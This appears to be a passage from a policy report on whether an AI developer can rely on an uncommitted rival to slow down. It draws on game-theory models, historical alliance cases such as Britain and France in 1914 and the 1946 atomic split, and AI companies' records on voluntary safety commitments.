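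These models also seem to conflict on whether rivals should know more about each other. According to Roussel and colleagues, Armstrong's model shows that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. The difference comes largely from timing. Armstrong's developers choose once, so one that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut corners and no later chance to respond to what the rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep watching and responding, which gives each a reason not to cheat.

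In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how much rivals invest in safety when they do not know each other's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues group this study with Armstrong's work as finding that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are level, and that restraint is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. Roussel and colleagues' own model deals instead with uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the limits of the model's middle range from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. B may therefore be more willing to pause if it doubts that the race can be won, but less willing if it suspects that A is secretly still racing.

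In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in three steps. They start with the payoffs given in the previous chapter and lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, arguing that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think. This change alone does not end the dilemma, because if its rival holds back, a state still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back too.

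Next, they question whether the winner could dominate the loser. For example, a follower might steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and the leader might lose control of its own systems. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, so a state that was certain its partner would hold back would be indifferent between racing and holding back. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, such as a lower risk of military escalation. Taking these numbers at face value, a state should now hold back if it thinks the chance that its partner will hold back is more than one-third.

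The last step is the hardest to apply to a partner that has not committed. Many of the benefits described, such as enforceable safety rules and joint research, require an agreement between states. If A and B just happened to slow down at the same time, they might not get those benefits, and the payoff might stay closer to 3.

Katzke and Futerman also describe the race as a stag hunt, and add that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. A mild preference is enough to make mutual restraint stable, but it may not justify relying on a partner. If A would gain only 0.5 by holding back with B and lose 8 by holding back alone, it would need to be 94 percent sure that B would hold back too.

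### Five questions about the partner

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four correspond to the payoffs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the previous chapter, but A now has to estimate those payoffs for B. The fifth is B's confidence in A. All five factors are restated in the table as questions A could ask before a six-week delay.

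| Factor | What it refers to | Question about B |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | B's estimate of the chance that A cooperates | Does B believe that A will really delay for six weeks? |
| Shared upside | B's *a*, if both cooperate | What would B do with six weeks of testing, and how much does it value that? |
| Low exposure | B's *b*, if only B cooperates | Could B afford the delay if A secretly kept training? |
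| Low advantage | B's *c*, if only A cooperates | Would racing on put B in front, and what would that be worth to it? |
| Shared downside | B's *d*, if neither cooperates | How much harm does B expect a race to do to B itself? |

Before A acts, B may hesitate because it doubts A or would lose too much by slowing down alone. Once A has visibly delayed its run, those worries shrink, and B mainly has to compare *a* with *c*. A should therefore look especially closely at what B could gain by continuing to race. A six-week delay gives B the chance to take the lead if it is four weeks behind, but helps it much less if it is a year behind. Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together.

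Customers, courts and regulators can also change B's answers. Fines for skipping safety tests lower *c*, and customers who pay more for well-tested models raise *a*. These incentives would affect B even if it completely distrusted A. A may learn more by checking whether B's largest customers insist on testing than by asking B's managers whether they support a slowdown.

B's interests also depend on whether it expects to face the same choice again. If A and B will each train many more models, B has a reason to cooperate now, because A could refuse to cooperate next time. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress may make this repeated game more like a single round. B would then have less to lose by taking advantage of A.

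### When the partner sees less danger

All these arguments become much weaker if A and B disagree about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know how likely a disaster is at each level of capability. Roussel and colleagues treat how bad losing control would be as an objective fact, and leave the case where each side has its own belief about it to future work.

Suppose A puts the danger at 0.9 in the half-speed example above, where pacing is stable at 0.5 or above. A concludes that B will pace if B expects A to pace. But if B puts the danger at 0.4, it will think racing is the only sensible choice. B could race even if it is rational, is well informed about A's plans, and has honestly told A that it would slow down if the danger were greater.

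Askell and colleagues describe how such a disagreement can spread. A less cautious company sees little harm in racing while others hold back. A more cautious company realizes this and becomes less confident that anyone will cooperate in return. It also expects more harm if the less cautious company gets ahead. It may then decide to race too, although its view of the danger has not changed.

Surveys suggest that people disagree widely about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control, so about half or more put the chance lower. In 2023, 61 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatens humanity's future. When YouGov asked specifically about human extinction that year, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned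 that AI would cause it.

Industry leaders also disagree about what to fear most. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, according to Fudenberg and Koh. But the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*. Someone with that view might agree with Amodei about the chance of an accident and still want to race, because they think losing would be worse.

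Governments' interests are harder to judge. Roussel and colleagues argue that officials increasingly take the danger seriously, citing the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. However, a government can sign a declaration and fund an institute without giving up any of its lead. In 2025, the United States published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. None of the surveys above included the same question for both company leaders and government officials, so they do not show how much A and B would differ if one were a developer and the other a state.

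B may also race even if it is very worried about the danger. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a background danger that continues after everyone has stopped racing. In this case, more background danger makes companies race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect. A should therefore find out how large B thinks the danger is and whether B thinks slowing down would reduce it.

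A can try to change B's mind by sharing evidence, such as the results of tests in which its own model behaved dangerously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's optimism about cooperation depends on a similar change of mind, since they expect cooperation only if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. But B may suspect A's motives. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics of pacing think government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. If A is ahead, B could likewise think that A's warning mainly serves to protect its lead. B would find the evidence more convincing if it could reproduce the results on its own models.

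Until B has seen such evidence, A should include the disagreement in its estimate. Suppose A is certain that B will follow its own interests, but thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that B sees enough danger for those interests to favour cooperation. Then B is at most 50 percent likely to cooperate, which is too low for a first mover that needs to be 67 percent sure.

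## What history shows about states that relied on uncommitted allies

States have relied on one another's help for much longer than AI developers have, and wars have shown which states were right to do so. A government usually has more evidence that its ally will help than A has about B, because the ally has often signed a treaty. Even so, allies break treaties often enough that political scientists have spent decades measuring the rate.

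### How often states honour written alliances

Researchers measure the reliability of allies by identifying wars that a treaty obliged an ally to join, then checking whether it did. Alan Sabrosky published an early count in 1980. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found allies far more reliable than he had. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to recent decades. Storm (2023) reviews these three studies in *Measuring alliance reliability*, written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) have since updated the data in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*

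| Study | Wars covered | When an alliance counts as honoured | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | The ally fought on its partner's side | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | The ally did what its treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same, but an ally that promised to fight must have sent 1,000 troops or lost 100 | 50% (41% for defence pacts) |
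| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Several definitions compared | About two-thirds |

Sabrosky's figure is low largely because his definition counts it against allies when they stay out of a war, even if they never promised to fight. Many treaties oblige their members only to consult each other or to stay neutral, and others cover only certain attackers. The United States, for example, limited its obligations under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so that treaty did not require it to defend Pakistan when India attacked in 1971, though Storm notes that a separate agreement with Pakistan did apply. Leeds and colleagues excluded wars that did not meet a treaty's conditions, and they counted a state as reliable if it had promised neutrality and stayed neutral.

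Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used much the same method as Leeds and colleagues, so the difference between 74.5 and 50 percent comes mainly from the years after 1945. Storm's figures for defence pacts imply that allies honoured 36 of 59 before 1945 and only 6 of 43 afterwards, a fall from 61 to 14 percent.

Some of that fall comes from how cases are counted. On this data, the United States has not honoured any alliance commitment since 1945. But Storm finds only five cases in which it clearly had a commitment to honour, and two of those come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting against the other. Another case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys, but the United States did not join the fighting, so the case is counted as a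 broken commitment. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, and trace much of the drop in that group to a few closely related cases.

A first mover that needed to be 67 percent sure of its partner would rely on a treaty ally if it believed Leeds and colleagues and would refuse if it believed Berkemeier and Fuhrmann. But neither study's figure is a good estimate of *p* even for an average treaty ally, and both are worse estimates for a partner like B.

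### Why these rates do not carry over to partners without a treaty

The measured rates at which allies keep their commitments may be too low for alliances in general, because a government planning a war will prefer a target whose allies look unlikely to come. Alliances that everyone believes in may never be tested. Storm calculates that wars tested 53 percent of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. NATO is among the untested alliances. Peaceful surroundings can also make an ally look more reliable than it is. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like better partners mainly because they tend to be in quiet regions, where nobody calls on them to fight.

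States also choose what to sign. In an earlier paper, *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds studied the alliance treaties of 1815 to 2003 and found that treaties between democracies more often required only consultation and set more limits on when members had to fight. They argue that leaders who expect serious consequences for breaking a promise avoid making promises they might not keep. A high rate of kept promises may therefore show that states promise carefully, and a state that refuses to promise may have foreseen that it would not come to its partner's aid.

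The refusal could also mean the opposite, since two countries with nearly identical interests may see no point in a treaty. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, treat an alliance as a way to make a state's claims about its future conduct more believable, and they point out that some friendships need this more than others. So A cannot simply subtract a standard discount for the missing signature from the rate for treaty allies, because it does not know whether the discount should be large, small or negative.

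The research on treaties is more useful for explaining why allies fail. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) links broken commitments to changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy after it signs. An ally that meant its promise may have changed in these ways by the time war comes. The same can happen to a partner that has been encouraging but has signed no treaty.

### Why a partner may stay uncommitted on purpose

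The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) that allies fear both abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a conflict they want to avoid. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. If Britain firmly promises to support France, France has less reason to look for other allies, but it may also take a harder line with Germany and start a war that Britain then has to fight. If Britain promises nothing, it can still decide whether to fight, but it may lose France as an ally.

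Snyder adds that a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, because an ally that isn't sure of support will be more careful and more willing to listen. A firm commitment gives the state more influence over its enemy. Before 1914, Britain wanted to restrain France without alienating it and to deter Germany without provoking it, but no single message could do all of this.

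States also have reason to hold back if a new alliance would shift the balance of power, because the common enemy might attack before the alliance takes effect. *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith, 2021) shows that the allies can avoid this by offering the enemy concessions, but that such a bargain is possible only if they limit the alliance's strength or build it slowly. Two states may therefore settle for a weaker alliance even when both want a full one.

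B could have similar motives. It might intend to delay its run but refuse to promise, because a promise would bind it while a third developer, C, kept training. It might also expect A to test its models more thoroughly if A is a little unsure of B.

A refusal to commit is therefore weaker evidence of unwillingness than it seems. Suppose A initially puts the chance that B is willing at 70 percent, and expects 60 percent of willing partners and 90 percent of unwilling ones to refuse to commit. After B refuses, A should still put the chance at about 61 percent. If nearly all willing partners would commit when asked, A should lower its estimate much further after a refusal.

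### France's undefended coast, 1912 to 1914

Britain's dealings with France before the First World War are the best-known case of reliance without a commitment. During a crisis over Morocco in 1906, the French government asked whether Britain would fight beside it against Germany. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, promised nothing, according to his later account to the House of Commons (Grey, 1914). The French replied that Britain would be unable to help, even if it wanted to, unless soldiers and sailors from both countries had already made plans. Grey thought this reasonable and allowed military talks, on the understanding that they bound nobody. He consulted three senior colleagues, and the rest of the Cabinet learned of the talks much later.

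In 1912 Britain and France both moved their fleets. Germany was building battleships quickly, so Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed bringing Britain's battleships home from the Mediterranean. France concentrated its own fleet in the Mediterranean, which left its northern and western coasts almost undefended.

Grey then put the position in writing in a letter to Paul Cambon, the French ambassador, on 22 November 1912. He wrote that consultation between experts "is not and ought not to be regarded as an engagement", and that the placing of the fleets did not rest on any agreement to fight together. If either government had serious reason to expect an attack, the two would discuss whether to act jointly. The letter's closing sentence said that if they decided on action, they would at once consider the plans of their general staffs. The official record of Grey's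 speech in 1914 omits that sentence, but Helfferich prints it in *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*. Helfferich was a German politician writing to blame Germany's enemies for the war, but the sentence is a fair reminder of how much planning there was.

The test came less than two years later. Miller's *SUPERIOR FORCE* records that on 29 July 1914, with war spreading, the Cabinet authorised Grey to tell the French and German ambassadors that Britain could not promise to join in or to stay out. By 2 August Germany was at war with Russia, France's ally. That afternoon Grey assured Cambon that, subject to Parliament's approval, the British fleet would do what it could to protect the French coast and shipping if the German fleet attacked them. The government said the same day that it still saw no good purpose in sending an army to France immediately. Germany then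 invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in 1839, and Britain declared war on 4 August. Two days later it decided to send four infantry divisions.

France got the support it had counted on, and historians have disagreed ever since about why. Grey told the Commons that each member should look into his own heart to decide how far friendship created an obligation. He rested his case on British interests, arguing that if Britain stayed silent, France might withdraw its fleet from the Mediterranean, where Britain no longer had enough ships to protect its trade alone. He also gave great weight to Belgium. Miller, in *The STRAITS Trilogy*, thinks Belgium mainly gave ministers a more comfortable reason for a decision they had already made, and that the secret talks, the naval position and above all British interests made intervention certain. Ramsay MacDonald, opposing Grey in the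 debate, denied that any such friendship could justify going to war for another country.

It is less clear that France had relied on Britain at all. Churchill insisted that the French had gone to the Mediterranean because they could not be strong in two seas and had chosen to be supreme in one, not as a favour to Britain. If he was right, France would have moved its ships whatever it expected from Britain, so the move was not reliance in the sense used here. Miller largely accepts that France had little choice, but thinks the French saw an advantage in the timing. By moving when the British did, they could later claim they had left their coast open because they trusted Britain. In August 1914 this argument persuaded Grey, who told Parliament that France was entitled to know at once where it stood.

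The French army also thought a small British contribution could lead to a large one. In 1910 a British general asked Ferdinand Foch, then head of the French staff college, what the smallest useful British force would be. "One single private soldier", Foch answered, and he promised to make sure the man was killed. Cambon drew the same conclusion when Grey gave the naval assurance, saying afterwards that the game was won because a great country does not make war by halves.

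Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but stayed neutral in 1914 because it considered the war aggressive and the alliance purely defensive. Britain did help France, although its letter to France had denied any obligation to do so.

Staying vague may also have helped cause the war. Snyder notes that the historian Luigi Albertini thought Grey could have averted it by taking a clear position either way, while A. J. P. Taylor disagreed. Grey eventually warned Germany that Britain would not stay neutral, but too late to affect German decisions.

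### The guarantee France never received, 1919

Five years later France made a much clearer sacrifice for a promise. At the Paris peace conference, French leaders wanted to separate the Rhineland, the German territory west of the Rhine, from the rest of Germany and to keep Allied troops on the river. Britain and the United States refused. On 14 March 1919 David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, and President Woodrow Wilson instead offered Georges Clemenceau a promise that both countries would come to France's aid immediately if Germany attacked it without provocation. In return, France would give up its demand for a separate Rhineland.

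Clemenceau accepted the exchange after weeks of bargaining for further concessions. Germany would keep the Rhineland but could station no forces there, and Allied troops would occupy it for up to 15 years, leaving in stages. He also obtained Article 429 of the Treaty of Versailles, which let the Allies delay the last withdrawal if they judged the guarantees against German aggression insufficient. Marshal Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies, opposed the exchange because he did not believe that a promise of help from overseas could replace the Rhine as a line of defense.

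Britain and the United States each signed a treaty of guarantee with France on 28 June 1919. The British treaty would come into force only when the American one was ratified. Parliament approved the British treaty within weeks, but the American one needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and Wilson's opponents had won control of the Senate in November 1918. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919 and again in March 1920, and it never voted on the guarantee to France. Britain's obligation therefore lapsed along with America's.

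In this kind of failure, the partner is willing but unable to deliver. Wilson had meant his offer, and he was still president when it collapsed, though a stroke had disabled him in October 1919. But he lacked the power to bind his country, and Clemenceau's government could have seen this from the American constitution and the election results. France had also tied its two guarantees together, so it lost both when one legislature failed to act. A British treaty that did not depend on American ratification would have been worth much more to France than half the value of the two guarantees it expected.

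Clemenceau's precaution also failed. Article 429 allowed the Allies to extend the occupation, but France would have needed the agreement of the governments that had just let it down. A fallback is of little use to a first mover if it needs the same partner's cooperation. The last occupying troops left in 1930, about five years early, and Germany sent its army back into the Rhineland in March 1936.

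### Britain's bet on American supplies, 1940 and 1941

In May 1940, as German armies overran France, Britain's Chiefs of Staff considered whether Britain could fight on alone. Their paper of 25 May, *British Strategy in a Certain Eventuality*, assumed that the United States would give full economic and financial support. They did not think Britain had any chance of success without it. The United States was neutral, and its law required countries at war to pay cash for arms.

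Churchill, now prime minister, had tried to find out how safe this assumption was. On 15 May he asked President Franklin Roosevelt for the loan of 40 or 50 old destroyers. He wrote that Britain would pay dollars for as long as it could, but that he would like to feel reasonably sure of getting supplies when it could no longer pay. Roosevelt replied that he could not lend destroyers without Congress and that this was the wrong time to ask it. On 10 June he said in a speech that the United States would extend its material resources to the opponents of force. When the French prime minister pleaded for more a few days later, Roosevelt promised further supplies but told him that this implied no military commitment, since only Congress could make one.

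In 1940, Britain relied on American help that the United States had not yet committed to giving. It took over France's arms orders in America and kept placing new ones, although it could see that its gold and dollars would run out. In September, Roosevelt traded 50 destroyers for leases on bases in British territories, without asking Congress. He won re-election in November, and in December Churchill told him that Britain would soon be unable to pay. In March 1941, Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the president supply countries whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States.

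American interests are the simplest explanation. If Britain fell, Germany might acquire the Royal Navy, and the Atlantic would no longer protect the United States. Churchill warned Roosevelt in May 1940 that a later British government might have to bargain with the fleet to get tolerable terms from Germany. British planners could also see American public opinion moving in their direction. Roosevelt's opponent in the 1940 election, Wendell Willkie, supported aid to Britain too, so the bet depended less on Roosevelt than it might seem.

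Britain's other options were also very poor. Some ministers wanted to explore peace terms in late May, but most expected any terms Hitler offered to leave Britain at his mercy. In the break-even formula, *d* was almost as bad as *b*, so even a modest chance of help justified acting. Britain would have had good reason to fight on even if Roosevelt's friendly remarks had been weak evidence, so its success doesn't show that they were strong evidence.

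In the spring of 1940, France and Britain both relied on President Roosevelt for help. Americans sympathized with both countries, but France was defeated before significant help could arrive, while Britain was able to hold out for the nine months Congress took to pass Lend-Lease. That law gave Britain supplies but not soldiers. British and American officers drew up joint plans in Washington from January to March 1941, but the United States entered the war only in December, after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it.

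### The atomic partnership that ended in 1946

Britain was less fortunate with the atomic bomb. Its scientists had shown in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and had shared their results with the Americans, whose project then outgrew the British one. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their efforts. They also agreed that neither country would use the weapon against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Churchill let the American president decide what share of any post-war industrial benefits would be fair. Britain then sent many of its best nuclear scientists to America and put off building large plants of its own.

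The agreement was vague about what would happen after the war. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park and initialled a short note providing for full military and commercial collaboration to continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. They kept the note secret, and Roosevelt's staff misfiled the American copy.

Roosevelt died in April 1945, and British voters removed Churchill in July. In November, their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, and Canada's prime minister signed another brief statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help building a plant, Truman told Attlee in April 1946 that he did not think the statement required this. Congress was meanwhile writing a law to put atomic energy under civilian control. Most of its members knew nothing of the wartime agreements, but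 they knew that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had been arrested in March for passing secrets to the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, ended nearly all exchange of information. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if he had seen the agreement.

Secrecy had protected the agreements during the war, but it left no one to defend them afterward. The reasons for the partnership had also changed. In 1943 the United States wanted British scientists and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By 1946 Germany and Japan had surrendered, the United States had a working bomb, and Britain had already contributed most of what it could. This resembles hold-up, except that the United States did not need to renegotiate.

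Without the American help it had relied on, Britain took several years longer to build a bomb. But its scientists had come home with much of what they had learned. The government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one in October 1952. Congress allowed close cooperation again in 1958, when Britain once more had something to trade.

### Whether a partner's record predicts its conduct

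After 1946 a British minister might have concluded that the United States was a country that broke its word. Scholars disagree about whether such conclusions are common or sound. The traditional view is that they are both. Snyder and Paul Diesing argued that a state can earn a reputation for loyalty by supporting its allies and benefit from it later. American presidents have used the same reasoning to justify wars. Lyndon Johnson warned that if the United States were driven out of Vietnam, no country could have the same confidence in American promises again.

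Jonathan Mercer disputed this in 1996. He argued, as Henry (2020) explains in *What Allies Want*, that people attribute behaviour they like to circumstances and behaviour they dislike to character. A state that helps its ally therefore gets no reputation for loyalty, because the ally thinks the state had no choice. A state that fails to help may look disloyal, but its allies will not necessarily expect the same next time. Daryl Press was similarly sceptical in 2005, after studying Cold War and pre-war crises in which leaders judged their opponents' threats mainly by present power and interests.

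Statistical studies have found the opposite. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, Douglas Gibler found in 2008 that leaders who had violated agreements were less likely to form alliances later. In *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), Crescenzi and colleagues used alliance histories from 1816 to 2000 and found that states with a record of upholding agreements were significantly more likely to join new ones. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo showed in 2015 that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes faced more challenges afterwards.

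These findings show that governments act as if the past matters, which is some evidence against Mercer's view. They do not show that governments are right to do so, because a state that everyone avoids after one broken promise might have kept the next one. Governments also do not treat unreliable partners as worthless. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck, 2019) finds that states with unreliable allies spread the risk by having more allies.

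Henry thinks allies watch one another for signs of shared interests and do not care about loyalty for its own sake. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954 and 1955, American officials worried that they would look disloyal if they pressed Taiwan's government to give up some disputed islands. But most of America's other allies feared a war and were urging them to do so. Unconditional support for Taiwan would have made the United States look more dangerous to those allies.

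If Henry is right, A can learn from B's record only where B's past choices reveal something about its present interests. Suppose B once cut short its safety tests to beat a competitor to market. That helps A predict what B will do if B faces a close competitor again, but much less if B has since gained customers who insist on testing. A also learns less from B's kept promises if B promised only what it wanted to do anyway, as Chiba, Johnson and Leeds think careful democracies do.

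### What separated the successes from the failures

The differences among the four cases fit Leeds's finding about changes after an agreement is made. The table lists the conditions when each partner had to act.

| Case | Shared danger | Joint preparation | Domestic approval | Continuity of leadership | Did help come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1914 | Rising fast | Eight years of staff talks | Both main parties in favour | Grey still in office | Yes |
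| France, 1919 | Fading | Little beyond the wartime alliance | The Senate never voted | Wilson in office but disabled | No |
| Britain, 1940–41 | Rising fast | Arms orders, then staff talks | Congress passed Lend-Lease | Roosevelt re-elected | Yes, in supplies |
| Britain, 1946 | Defeated, with a new one emerging | Extensive | Congress unaware of the agreements | Roosevelt dead, Churchill out | No |

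Shared danger looks like the most important condition. Britain and the United States helped when they feared what would happen to them if their partner lost, and they lost interest when that fear receded. Written assurances had little to do with whether help came. The most explicit promise, made in 1919, failed completely, while Britain did help after the 1912 letter, which denied that there was any promise.

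Joint preparation made it possible for partners to help, but no more likely that they would. Without the staff talks with France, Britain could not have put an army there within weeks in August 1914. But Britain and the United States had never worked together more closely than on the atomic bomb, and that partnership still ended. Preparation may even be harmful if the first mover mistakes it for a partner's decision to help. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, admitted privately in 1911 that the staff talks had led the French to expect support, and that he did not see how to avoid this.

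Domestic approval mattered most when the leader giving the assurance lacked the power to carry it out. Roosevelt told the French that only Congress could commit the country, and he pressed Congress until it acted. Wilson offered more than he could deliver, and Roosevelt's atomic promises never reached the legislators who would later have to respect them. A should likewise check whether B's board or legislature has approved what its leader says.

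New leaders can make outsiders doubt a country's assurances generally, and they may also feel less bound by an informal understanding than the leaders who made it. Truman, for example, had not been at Quebec or Hyde Park. But leadership and danger changed at almost the same time in 1945, so we cannot tell from this case whether a healthy Roosevelt, still president in 1946, would have continued the partnership.

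Four cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, particularly when most of those conditions were favourable together in the successes and unfavourable together in the failures. The cases also cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Historians know them well because the stakes were enormous and the archives are full, and nobody has a list of the occasions when a state considered relying on an uncommitted ally and decided against it. Hindsight can also make the outcome seem more predictable than it was. On 1 August 1914, a well-informed French diplomat might reasonably have put the chance of British help below one half.

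All four cases also involve friendly democracies facing a third country. Germany's invasion of Belgium settled an argument in London that years of talks had not. A and B may never get an equally plain warning, or may get it only after the dangerous system has been built. If B is a rival, it may also see A's weakness as an opportunity, whereas Britain had good reason to fear a weak France. Cold War arms control by unilateral steps is a closer parallel for rivals. A danger from AI itself could give two rivals a shared enemy, as Germany was for Britain and France, but only if both believed in the danger before it arrived.

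## What AI developers have promised and what they have done

AI developers have a much shorter record than states do. They made their first joint promises to the White House in 2023 but have made many more since. Researchers have checked how well they kept some of them. If A and B are both developers, this record is the closest thing A has to a history of alliances.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

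In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to report publicly on what their models could do. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and the White House set up no system to monitor compliance.

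Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. On average, companies earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13 percent.

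A should not treat 53 percent as the chance that a developer keeps its word. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information under one of the eight commitments. But the scoring was generous where the wording was vague. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with the child-safety group Thorn, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also could not tell whether companies would have done the same without the commitments.

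All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, as promised, which helps to sell the models. They averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero, though some may have had good reason to keep their security measures quiet. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. This looks like what Chiba, Johnson and Leeds suspected of careful states, that they mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

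In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. Read literally, this commits them to stop even if rivals continue. The easier part of the promise was to publish, by the next summit in Paris in February 2025, frameworks explaining how they would do this. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had still not published one, including all three Chinese signers, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

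*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have promised more than they did.

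The frameworks' wording matters more to A than these totals. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision. If B's framework is worded this way, B can keep training without breaking it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework, and recommends independent reviews. Anthropic had promised such reviews, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

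A California law, SB 53, has since given these documents some legal force. A large developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. This still falls short of a commitment by the test in the first chapter, because the fine is too small to deter a company that would lose six weeks of its lead by complying.

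The table compares the six companies that signed a further accord with the White House in September 2026. The right-hand column covers only the part of each framework about who makes decisions, who checks them and what the board sees.

| Company | 2023 indicators met, in Wang and colleagues | Risk governance score, in Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% |
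| Google | 77% | 12% (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | 15% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 23% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |

Google did nearly as well as OpenAI and Anthropic at showing that it had kept its 2023 promises, but its later framework committed it to very little. A company can keep a clean record by promising little, which is another reason for A to look at what B promised before counting how often B kept its word.

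### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' rules include clauses about their rivals' conduct. These clauses are the closest thing to a published account of how B would respond to A.

| Document | What the developer would do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | "Stop competing with and start assisting" a rival | The rival shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first |
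| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | It "may adjust" its own safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version | Its adoption of the safeguards "may depend" on others | Whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, until February 2026 | Stop training | The model crosses a danger threshold and Anthropic cannot be sure it is safe |
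| The same policy, since February 2026 | Delay as needed | Anthropic cannot show that it has contained the risk, and it still has a lead |

OpenAI's Charter goes furthest towards cooperation. It promises that if a safety-conscious rival that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) first, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. The Charter gives as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. But OpenAI would judge whether the rival shared its values, and the Charter leaves the details to be worked out case by case. When Altman endorsed pacing in 2026, he spoke of slower progress at OpenAI, not of helping Anthropic finish first. A rival would therefore be rash to plan on OpenAI's help.

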